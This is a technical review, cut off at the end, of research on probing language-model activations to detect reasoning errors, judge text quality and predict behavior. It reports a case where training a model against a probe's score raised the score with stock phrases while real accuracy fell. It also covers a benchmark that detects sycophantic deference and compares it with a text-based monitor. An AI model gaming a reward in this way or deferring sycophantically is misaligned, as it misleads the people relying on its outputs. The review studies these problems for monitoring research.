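In one example, the model had to calculate how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 liters a day. It correctly computed 260 liters a day but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The model rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gave a 0.93 probability of an error. The probe scored the solution as a whole. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) examines the separate task of locating the step that went wrong.

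The results for other models are uneven:

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated on 100 problems | AUROC on 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
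| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The cross-validated scores are biased upward because Yuan and colleagues used them to choose the best layer. For the 1.5B model, the score fell by almost 0.2 on new problems. The highest score, 0.977 for the 72B model, was not checked on new problems.

Yuan and colleagues think the 7B and 14B models score lower because their errors are fewer and less systematic. Another possible explanation is that some solutions were cut off. The 72B model solved fewer problems than the 3B model, which is odd, and the researchers capped solutions at 512 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the experiment. A solution that hits the cap before reaching an answer counts as wrong and breaks off mid-calculation, which a probe at the last token could easily detect. If many solutions ended this way, some of the highest scores would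 partly measure whether the model had finished.

Yuan and colleagues claim that the signal is present from the first step. A probe on the 3B model's activation at the end of that step reached an AUROC of 0.787 (95% confidence interval 0.634 to 0.840). This test used 89 problems, on which a probe on the full solution reached 0.800, not 0.956. A text baseline using only the first step's words reached 0.590. They interpret the 0.197 gap between the first-step probe and this baseline as information that the model conceals.

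The gap between the probe and the text baseline is weaker evidence than it looks. The lower end of the probe's interval is close to the baseline's score, which is reported without an interval. By the end of the first step, the model has also processed the whole problem, while the text baseline was given only that step. The probe's advantage could therefore come from information about which problem the model was solving.

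### An error or a hard problem?

Linear probes can detect how hard a problem is. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) studied this in five model families, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that linear probes predict difficulty for humans as well as neural networks do. Models get hard problems wrong more often, so a probe that detects only difficulty can still have a high AUROC for correctness.

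Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give a real case with two programming tasks. The same model attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Now take a predictor that knows only each task's success rate. It gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs:

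| Successful attempt | Failed attempt | Pairs | Which gets the higher score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | The success |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | The failure |

With ties counting as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task it is exactly 0.5, because all attempts at the same task get the same score. The pooled figure would look impressive in a probing paper, even though the predictor cannot separate successful from failed attempts at the same task.

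Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between),

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 18/100. It shrinks quickly as problems are added. With 50 easy and 50 hard problems and ten attempts at each, there are 250,000 pairs, of which only 900 share a problem, so λ is 0.0036. Raising the within-problem AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would then add less than 0.002 to the pooled score. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled score contains no comparison between attempts at the same problem. Yuan and colleagues' 0.956 comes from a design of this kind.

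Several datasets with repeated attempts show that scores can be much higher when problems are pooled than within individual problems. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut reached an AUROC of 0.873 using a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the solution being scored. He also reconstructed an earlier probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a solution. At the fourth token, it scored 0.849 across pooled problems but 0.496, about chance, within problems. A later probe trained to separate attempts at the same problem detected only a small signal, concentrated in three problems that the model rarely failed.

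The same effect appears without a probe. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) scored solutions by the logit gap, a measure of how certain the model is of its tokens. The AUROC was 0.799 across all solutions but 0.583 when comparing solutions to the same question. In the overall comparison, about 99% of the pairs of right and wrong solutions came from different questions.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested early warnings of failure in agents, which are models that work through a task by taking actions such as editing code. Among runs of the same task, the early monitors had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. Prediction improved later in a run. The researchers estimate that stopping runs predicted to fail would save resources only if this AUROC were about 0.84 to 0.93. Knowing which tasks are hard still helped them decide where to spend computation.

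None of this rules out a real error signal. Bulut studied early tokens and acknowledges that activations at intermediate answers, where Zhang and colleagues probed, may carry information about the particular attempt.

Yuan and colleagues ran a within-problem control. They generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong solutions, which left 13 to 24 problems per model. They report the difference between the probe's scores for wrong and right solutions as Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. Cohen's d was 0.55 for the 3B model, 0.63 for the 7B, 0.13 for the 14B and 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was −0.30 for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the probe scored right solutions as slightly more erroneous than wrong ones, though with 14 problems this could easily be chance.

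Converting the d values to AUROC makes them comparable with the headline figure of 0.956. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A d of 0.55 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, and a d of 0.13 to about 0.54. So the 3B probe probably detects something about the individual solution, but far less than you would expect from the headline figure.

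A probe can also pass the within-problem test without revealing anything that isn't already in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection* studied a looped model, which runs its activations through the same layers repeatedly. In 73 held-out pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time. The model's token probabilities and the features of the question scored 52%, about chance. But a text baseline given the same 48 tokens scored 75%, so the text could explain the probe's success even though question difficulty could not.

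### Choosing among several answers

A probe that detects errors should be able to pick a good answer from several attempts at the same problem. Detecting that the problem is hard would not help, because the difficulty is the same for every attempt. Yuan and colleagues sampled up to 12 solutions per problem and kept the one the probe gave the lowest error score. With 12 samples from the 3B model, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for majority vote, which takes the most common answer. At least one of the 12 was right for 88% of problems. With the 7B model, the probe reached 70%, slightly below random choice at 72%.

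Majority vote is a demanding comparison because it uses all 12 answers. The comparison with random choice is more informative. A probe that separated right from wrong solutions to the same problem with an AUROC near 0.956 would have found many more of the available right answers.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course report by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), had more success with Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers, and fitted a logistic regression probe to the activation at the end of its reasoning. On 406 held-out problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.98 when pooled across problems and averaged 0.93 within a problem. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% for a single solution to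 67.0%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain was 8.6 percentage points.

The small model often gave more than one answer in the same response. In 490 responses, it first gave a right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. A probe fitted at the start of each answer gave the right answers an average score of 0.86 and the wrong ones 0.15. When both answers were right, the score hardly changed (0.87 and 0.82). Both answers in each response were to the same problem, so the probe must have been tracking the answers.

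The immediate reason selection worked so much better here is the high within-problem AUROC. Countdown is also a narrow task on which the model had trained, and checking a finished equation takes only simple arithmetic. The gain would be smaller measured against majority vote, if voting helps on Countdown as much as it did on MATH.

However, the probe's score also depended on wording that tends to accompany right answers. When Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a model with the probe's score as its reward, the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.99, but the share of right answers fell from 30% to 17%. By the end, every response contained several kinds of stock phrase, such as "step by step" and "verified", that had accompanied right answers in the probe's training data. Separating correctness from such cues would require labels that do not coincide with them.

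### Trying to correct the reasoning

Picking an answer leaves the model's computation alone. Yuan and colleagues also tried three ways of using the probe or the activations to make the model reason better. The first was steering. With ŵ as the probe direction scaled to length 1, they changed each activation to

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ.

At α = 1 this removes the activation's component along the probe direction, and larger values reverse its sign. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to 56% at best and fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64%, its best result, at α = 8.

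They also asked each model to review and correct its solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points in both models. Using the probe to choose between the original and the revision restored the original accuracy. Revising only the solutions that were wrong raised accuracy by just 1 point, so the main obstacle was the models' inability to correct their mistakes, and even a perfect probe would hardly have helped.

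The last intervention patched activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Replacing the activations lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the old and new activations equally lowered it to zero. In the 7B model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, an exception to the claim that all the interventions failed. Both 7B percentages are rounded multiples of one fifteenth, so this gain is probably two problems out of 15.

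Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their patching result supports this less than they suggest, because inserting activations from another solution may have disrupted the computation regardless of what the error signal does. Steering is the more relevant test, and its effects were small and inconsistent. Yeung and Ramaswamy also found no clear effect on Countdown, where steering along the probe direction gave accuracy between 7 points lower and 2 points higher than steering along a random one.

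In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched much more thoroughly for a useful direction. They built ChainSearch, a version of Countdown with six input numbers in which the model writes out each move and can go back to an earlier state. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch, which let them test every layer and attention head and rule out that the model had already seen the test problems. Zhang and colleagues could not rule this out, because MATH was public before the models they probed were trained. The small model solved 71% of its problems, so there were plenty of both right and wrong solutions.

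Each position in a solution is labeled for whether the final answer will be right and whether the target can still be reached from the current numbers without backtracking. Both labels can in principle be computed exactly, without a language model as judge, but the reachability labels may contain mistakes. The paper presents 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for the target 425, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425.

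Early in the solution, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The test used over 16,000 solutions, and none of their targets appeared in the probes' training data. Problem difficulty may still account for part of the score, because AUROC is computed across solutions to different problems.

Nwadike and colleagues compared three kinds of steering direction: the weights of a linear probe, a difference of means, and a vector optimized directly to make the correct final answer more likely. They varied the layer, part of the model, position and strength of the steering, chose settings on validation data, and tested them on 256 or 512 new problems. In the main experiment on attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers. The difference of means corrected 5 answers and made 4 correct ones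 wrong. The optimized vector corrected 5 and made 3 wrong, and the probe direction, applied to all 22 available heads, corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. When they steered more often, more answers changed, mostly for the worse.

With 256 problems, a gain of one or two points would be hard to detect. The optimized vector's failure is still informative, because the vector was trained directly to produce right answers and did not depend on a probe having found the correct direction. One plausible explanation is that a fixed vector cannot specify what to do next. The right step is to multiply 10 by 50 in one puzzle and to subtract 7 in another, so adding the same vector to both would help only if the model had some general way of reasoning better that the vector could switch on.

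### A direction for the answer itself

Steering works better when the direction represents a particular answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) fitted difference-of-means probes at the last token before the model began to reason. The probes predicted whether the model would eventually answer yes or no, regardless of which was correct. They tested five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on four tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a claim about sports is plausible. They shuffled the order of the options so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting the letter A or B.

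The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), the task where reasoning generally improved accuracy most. This makes sense if the models work out those answers while reasoning but have largely settled the others in advance. In 18 of the 20 combinations, replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers.

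Cox and colleagues then added or subtracted the direction at every token the model generated. This often flipped correct answers, more often than random orthogonal directions of the same length did. The written reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. After steering toward "yes", one model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him shooting a free throw was plausible. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the model's conclusion contradicted it.

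The steering continued through the final answer, so it may have partly acted on the choice of "yes" or "no" itself. The invented premises show that it also affected the earlier reasoning. Both effects could occur even if the direction carried no information about which answer is right, and in these experiments the steering pushed the models from right answers to wrong ones.

Steering had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested. Its answers were also harder to predict in advance on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, anachronisms, the AUROC still exceeded 0.9, but steering flipped hardly any more answers than a random direction did. The researchers suspect that reasoning models' answers depend more on the text they write before answering.

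## Can a probe judge the reasoning as well as the answer?

Probes can predict some properties of a model's reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than for answers. In a test on 144,000 reasoning traces from each of two models, a probe detected failed traces only slightly better than a classifier that used simple features of the text. No single probe located the point of failure better than a rule based on the trace's length alone. Probes have done better on ratings of finished text and on some predictions of what a model will do next.

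### Why the final answer is a poor label

Many probes of reasoning traces, including that of Yuan and colleagues, are trained on labels for whether the final answer is right. But right answers often follow flawed steps. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyzed 10,734 traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of right answers came with reasoning that scored below the paper's quality cutoff, though a different cutoff would change that share. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to that text still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model used memorized knowledge that happened to agree with the answer key, and sometimes a later step corrected the mistake.

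Memorization may also explain what *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls miracle steps, where a right answer appears after a chain of reasoning that doesn't lead to it. The researchers had the models answer these problems without reasoning and collected several of the most likely answers. The right answer was among them in 83% of miracle-step cases.

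The opposite also happens, when a single late slip spoils a mostly sound solution. Researchers have therefore tried other labels, each with its own gap:

| Label | How researchers assign it | What it does not capture |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | A person or a model judges each step by itself | Whether the error affects the answer |
| Recoverability | The model continues from a given step many times, and they count the right answers | Whether the continuations are sound |
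| Effect of an error | They insert an error and check whether it carries through | Errors the model makes by itself |
| Logical validity | They apply the rules of logic | Whether the premises are true |
| Rated quality | Experts or a stronger model score the text | Anything the raters overlook |
| Behavior | They run the model many times and record what it does | Whether the reasoning is good |

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example of the third label. The researchers inserted errors into reasoning traces in which Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT had reached the right answer, and another model judged whether each continuation bypassed the error or propagated it. Probes predicted this judgment from activations just before, at and after the error. On balanced data, they were 13 to 29 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The activations at and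 after the error also reflect which error the researchers inserted, so the probes may partly have learned that some errors are easier to bypass.

### Three kinds of failure

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, discussed earlier, used step correctness. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues instead used recoverability, the model's chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. They had the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 attempt 35,854 hard math problems, usually four times each, and divided every trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. For each wrong trace, they had the model continue 8 or 16 times from the start, from the first two steps and from every second step after that. The share of these continuations, called rollouts, that reach the right answer estimates recoverability at that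 point.

Here is an invented example with eight rollouts per step:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Best rate from here on | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the best rate from there on is

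V\*(t) = max V(t′) over all steps t′ ≥ t in the same trace.

The point of no return is the first step at which V\* is 0.1 or lower. In the example it is step 6, although the true point could be step 5, which had no rollouts. Choosing the first step with the lowest success rate would give step 2, even though the solution was still recoverable at step 4. On the real traces, the two rules agreed on only 15% of the points of no return for the 4B model and 12.5% for the 8B model.

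The position of this point defines three kinds of wrong trace:

- **Capability gap:** V\* is at most 0.1 from the start, so the model would probably fail however often it tried.
- **Derailed trace (a "PIT" in the paper):** the trace is recoverable at first, but not after some later step.
- **Near miss:** the trace is recoverable at every step tested, but the model still gave a wrong answer.

A model can make an error and correct it later, so the first incorrect step may not be the point of no return, and a judge who checks each step separately may flag a step other than that point. In rollouts, any continuation that reaches the right answer also counts as a success, even if its argument is invalid.

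### Detecting failed traces

Subhnil and colleagues first trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right, using a small transformer with four layers and 15 to 17 million parameters. For each step, the probe receives the activations of layers 23 and 24 at one token, and it can combine information from all the steps so far. It isn't restricted to a weighted sum of activations, as a linear probe is, so that restriction can't be the only reason if it performs poorly.

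The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A text baseline using eleven features, such as how often the model checked its work and where the answer appeared, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe would count as using information in the activations only if it beat the best baseline by 0.05. This probe beat it by about 0.035, which was below the threshold. The difference is still clearly above zero, and adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04. The activations probably contain information that the eleven features miss, but a better text classifier might find it too.

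Part of the 0.81 AUROC also reflects properties of the problem. After the researchers removed the influence of trace length, problem difficulty and three other variables from the probe's scores, the AUROC fell to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model.

They then checked which failures the probe missed, counting a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right:

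| Kind of failure | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 8B | Missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 80% | 72% |
| Derailed trace | 38% | 81% | 71% |
| Near miss | 9% | 47% | 49% |

The 50% cutoff partly explains the high miss rates. About 83% of the 8B model's traces were right, so a calibrated probe that is only moderately good at separating right from wrong will give many wrong traces a better than 50% chance of being right. A stricter cutoff would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

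After adjusting for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success, the 8B probe missed derailed traces 12.5 percentage points more often than near misses. The adjusted difference for the 4B model was 3.7 points, below the 8 points that the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth counting. Probes may miss derailed traces more often because these tend to end with a settled but wrong conclusion, while near misses end with visible doubt, but the study didn't test this.

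This ordering depends on the probe's training. With the 8B model, the probe scored a random derailed trace above a random near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, given the same input but trained on the rollout success rates of wrong traces, did so only 40% of the time. It may have learned the reverse order from its labels, because near misses by definition still have a fair success rate at the last step tested and derailed traces don't. The two probes also differed in their training schedules and in which steps they could combine, so we can't attribute the reversal to the labels alone.

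A logistic regression separated capability gaps from derailed traces only after the researchers transformed its input with transcoders, networks that approximate a layer's feed-forward part using a very large set of features, few of which are active at once. For the 8B model, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.72 on these features, against 0.67 for the best baseline without activations, a lead that just met the required margin. On ordinary activations it reached only 0.65, below the baseline, but this low score, too, does not mean the information is missing. The researchers suspect that the transcoders helped partly because they produce at least 40 times as many features, but they did not test an equal number of random features.

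### Finding the point of no return

Derailed traces tend to go wrong late. At the median, the point of no return came 70% of the way through the 4B model's traces and 75% of the way through the 8B model's. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that always guesses the same relative position:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1)),

where L is the number of steps and f is a single number fitted on other traces. With f = 0.75, the guess for a trace of 21 steps is step 15. A guess counts as correct if it is within two steps of the labeled one.

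For the 4B model, a transformer trained directly on the labeled points took activations from the whole finished trace. On 2,289 derailed traces from new problems, it was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the length rule, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8B model, the only probe tested was trained on success rates. It was correct 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the rule.

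The average of five of the transformer's training runs beat the length rule by 2.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0), so the result is not a complete null. A second average, from runs that weighted the training data differently, gained 1.7 points, but its interval included zero. The transformer and the rule also disagreed on about a third of the traces, so the transformer hadn't simply learned to guess a late step.

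Two problems could have hidden a stronger signal. Because of an indexing error, the researchers took each activation up to 512 tokens too early, and in about half the traces the activation meant for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, because they rest on only 4 to 16 rollouts per tested step. Of 815 traces labeled in two separate rounds, 84 got a different failure category the second time. The researchers think the noisy labels matter more, which seems reasonable because an error of 512 tokens is usually about one step and the scoring allows an error of two steps. Nobody knows how high a perfect probe could score against these labels.

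### A label that depends on the future

A probe that works while the model is still reasoning has a further difficulty, because the point of no return depends on V\*, which includes steps the model hasn't written yet.

Two wrong traces can be identical up to step 10, where the chance of success is 5%. In one, the model happens on a good approach at step 12, which raises the chance to 60%, and then makes an arithmetic error. In the other, the chance never recovers. The first trace reaches its point of no return after step 12, while the second has reached it by step 10. A probe at step 10 gets the same input for both, so it cannot distinguish them.

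Subhnil and colleagues express this as a split of the average squared error. Let s(t) be the text up to step t, and f any prediction made from it:

E[(V\*(t) − f(s(t)))²] = E[Var(V\*(t) | s(t))] + E[(E[V\*(t) | s(t)] − f(s(t)))²].

The first term measures how much V\* still varies among wrong traces with the same beginning. No probe can reduce it, whatever its labels or architecture, because the model computes its activations from the same text, so an exact prediction is possible only if this term is zero. The second term measures how far the prediction is from the best possible estimate, and a better probe can reduce it.

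They also prove that when every step has the final answer's label, a probe's best prediction with unlimited data is the average chance of success given the activations so far. This is an estimate of V, not V\*, and a drop in V doesn't show that the solution is beyond recovery. In practice, the 8B probe's score was only 0.005 lower at the point of no return than at other steps in a similar position.

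This argument shows that a null result for this label could come from how the label is defined, even with the best possible probe and activations. It doesn't explain why the transformer trained on the labeled points failed, because that transformer had the whole trace as input. It also doesn't show how large the obstacle is for other probes, because the researchers did not measure the first term.

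### Validity and plausibility

Logical validity doesn't have this problem, because the premises and conclusion fully determine it. But models often confuse validity with the truth of the conclusion. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on 1,280 syllogisms. Each was either valid with a false conclusion, such as "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats", or invalid with a true conclusion, such as "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines".

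When asked for an immediate verdict, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged valid arguments correctly 100% of the time if the conclusion was true and 61% of the time if it was false. For invalid arguments, its accuracy was 98% with false conclusions and 67.5% with true ones. The researchers average the two gaps to get the content effect:

½ × [(1.00 − 0.61) + (0.98 − 0.675)] ≈ 0.35.

A value of 0 means plausibility doesn't affect the model's judgments of validity, and 1 means it determines them. Letting the model reason first reduced the effect to 0.10.

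They then computed a difference-of-means direction for validity and another for plausibility, at the last token before the verdict. Adding or subtracting either direction in the later layers flipped nearly all of the model's verdicts on the matching task. The two directions were also similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models the paper examines most closely (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0). The validity direction had a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13 with a direction for whether one term is more general than another, and −0.12 to −0.17 with a direction for harmlessness.

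In some later layers, the plausibility direction also flipped many judgments about validity, and vice versa. Models whose two directions were more alike tended to confuse the two properties more. In a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity between the directions went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (p = 0.017).

The similarity can't fully explain the content effect, which was much smaller when the models reasoned first even though the similarity stayed about the same. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse the properties because most valid arguments in their training data also have true premises.

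The directions may also represent something narrower than logical validity. The researchers grouped the activations by the model's own verdict, not by the correct label, and recorded them just before the model gave that verdict. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, so both directions might partly represent a general tendency of the model to approve. The control tasks don't rule this out, since "more general" and "harmless" don't express approval in the same way.

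Still, one intervention suggests that the models can separate validity from plausibility. Subtracting the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task gives a direction pointing from plausibility to validity. Adding 1.5 times this direction at a well-chosen layer cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.35 to 0.07 and left its accuracy almost unchanged at 82%.

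A probe that detects only plausibility could score well on ordinary arguments, so a validity probe needs test data in which valid arguments often have false conclusions. Similarly, a probe that distinguishes deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning needs data in which the format doesn't reveal the type.

### Rating the quality of a text

Some of the clearest positive results come from probing models that grade text, often called LLM judges. The probe takes the judge's activations as input, and the judge may not be the model that wrote the text.

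Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, showed a model two texts and asked which was better in some respect, such as coherence. They then ran two versions of the prompt, one ending in "Choice 1" and the other in "Choice 2", and took the activation at the final token of each. With φ₁ and φ₂ as these activations, each minus its average over the dataset, their linear probe is

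p(first text is better) = σ(w·(φ₁ − φ₂)).

The prompts are identical except for the last token, so subtracting their activations cancels much of what they share, such as the topic. Removing the averages cancels the constant difference between the tokens "1" and "2". What remains should mostly reflect how well each choice fits the model's judgment.

On comparisons of chatbot answers, the probes reached an F1 score of about 0.8. F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of true positives that the classifier finds. Another version needed no labels and used the direction along which the differences varied most. Across six datasets and four model families, it agreed with human raters better than prompting the same model did in every case except the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

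The label-free probes probably detect a general preference for one of two choices, whatever the question. Maiya and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on pairs of news summaries from the SummEval dataset, using directions from five other datasets, including ones with short stories or questions about cause and effect. The F1 was 0.76 with every direction. This makes the probe a good way to extract the model's verdict, but doesn't show that the model represents coherence when nobody asks about it.

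Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested individual ratings instead of comparisons. Two judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B, rated SummEval summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted linear probes for ordered ratings to the activation just before the judge gave its score, using the experts' ratings of 1,280 summaries, and tested them on 320 others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. For Gemma 3:

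| Criterion | Judge's own score | Probe on full activation | Probe on selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The probes in the last column use 42 to 87 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, most of them inactive at any one time. These probes did about as well as those that use all 5,376 entries of the activation.

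The large gain on fluency may be partly because the judge and the experts applied different standards. The judge's instructions were to penalize formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case. The probe could learn the experts' standard from its training data, but the judge had no examples. Haldar and colleagues also acknowledge that summaries by the same system appear in both the training and test data. Only 16 systems wrote the summaries, so a probe could gain by recognizing a system's style and learning how good its summaries usually are.

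*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied probing to reasoning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote solutions to math and science problems, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 rated them from 1 to 5 for logic, factual accuracy, consistency with the problem, completeness and fluency. Simple classifiers, most often logistic regressions, then predicted DeepSeek-V3's ratings from the activations of four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as those models processed the same solutions.

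The classifiers reached an F1 of 80% to 90% when separating high ratings (4 or 5) from low ones, and 50% to 60% when predicting the exact rating, where random guessing would give about 20%. On most tasks, they scored over 20 points higher than the small models did when asked for a rating. Li and colleagues conclude that judging a solution takes less capacity than writing one.

Their results support the narrower claim that a small model's activations contain much of what is needed to predict DeepSeek's ratings. DeepSeek may give low ratings for logic to any solution with a wrong answer or an untidy layout, and the classifiers would learn to do the same. Most training sets also had fewer than 100 examples per rating, and the researchers chose the best of many combinations of layers and classifiers. Still, the classifiers were useful for selecting another model's training data, where they worked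 about as well as DeepSeek and better than random selection.

### Predicting behavior from a reasoning trace

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a benchmark of nine tasks to find out whether any method reveals more about a reasoning trace than reading it does. Most of the traces come from Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared linear probes, attention probes (which learn how much weight to give each token) and probes on sparse autoencoder features with two methods that use only the text. One was TF-IDF, a linear classifier based on how often each word occurs, and the other was a monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which they asked to judge the trace.

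They avoided labels based on a single run, because a model may behave differently the next time. For the task of predicting whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens, they ran the model 50 times from the same point and kept an example only if at least 45 runs agreed. They also matched positive and negative test examples by length, since longer traces are more likely to be near their end.

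The main score is the share of positive examples that a method classifies correctly, multiplied by the share of negative examples that it classifies correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but always answering "yes" gives 1 × 0 = 0. A method that ranks the examples well can therefore still score near zero if its threshold is badly placed, so the researchers also report AUROC.

Probes did best at predicting when reasoning would stop. After training on chemistry questions, moral dilemmas and other non-mathematical tasks, all three kinds of probe had AUROCs above 0.90 on math puzzles. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, mainly because it answered "yes" for 93% to 100% of the examples when only half were positive. TF-IDF also far outperformed GPT-5.2, which means much of the signal was in the text even though GPT-5.2 missed it.

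Another task was to detect whether a model had deferred to an authority. Some prompts included the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the label recorded whether such hints changed the model's answers to that question. In an early version the hint could be wrong, and monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96 because they could often succeed by checking whether the answer was right. The final version uses only correct hints. On familiar kinds of questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77, the linear probe 0.66 and TF-IDF 0.65. On questions about everyday physical tasks, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.46 without examples and TF-IDF to 0.40, while the attention probe scored highest at 0.67.

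A similar task was to detect whether the model had changed its judgment to agree with the user. The linear probe scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas but only about chance on sarcasm judgments. A simple measure of how undecided the model was during its reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm data. So a method that works on this task may be detecting uncertainty, which makes a model easier to sway, rather than deference itself.

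On average across the seven main tasks, probes and TF-IDF did somewhat better than GPT-5.2 on new kinds of data, but no method was best throughout. GPT-5.2 was better than most probes at telling whether a trace was unusually long for its question, probably because it could estimate how much reasoning the question needed.

In one task, methods had to tell from a single trace whether it led to the model's usual answer or a rarer one. The researchers ran the model at least 200 times on each question to see how often it gave each answer. Almost every method was near chance on new data. The methods may be too weak, or a single trace may contain no sign of how often the model reaches the same answer, in which case no probe could succeed.

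## Does a high score mean the probe reads the property?

A high score on new examples shows that something in the activations predicts the label, but it may not be the property the label stands for. If all the true statements in a dataset were short and all the false ones long, a probe that detected only length would look like a perfect truth probe. Length would then be a confound, a feature that goes with the label in the data. Researchers use several controls against such explanations, and each rules out only some of them:

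| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
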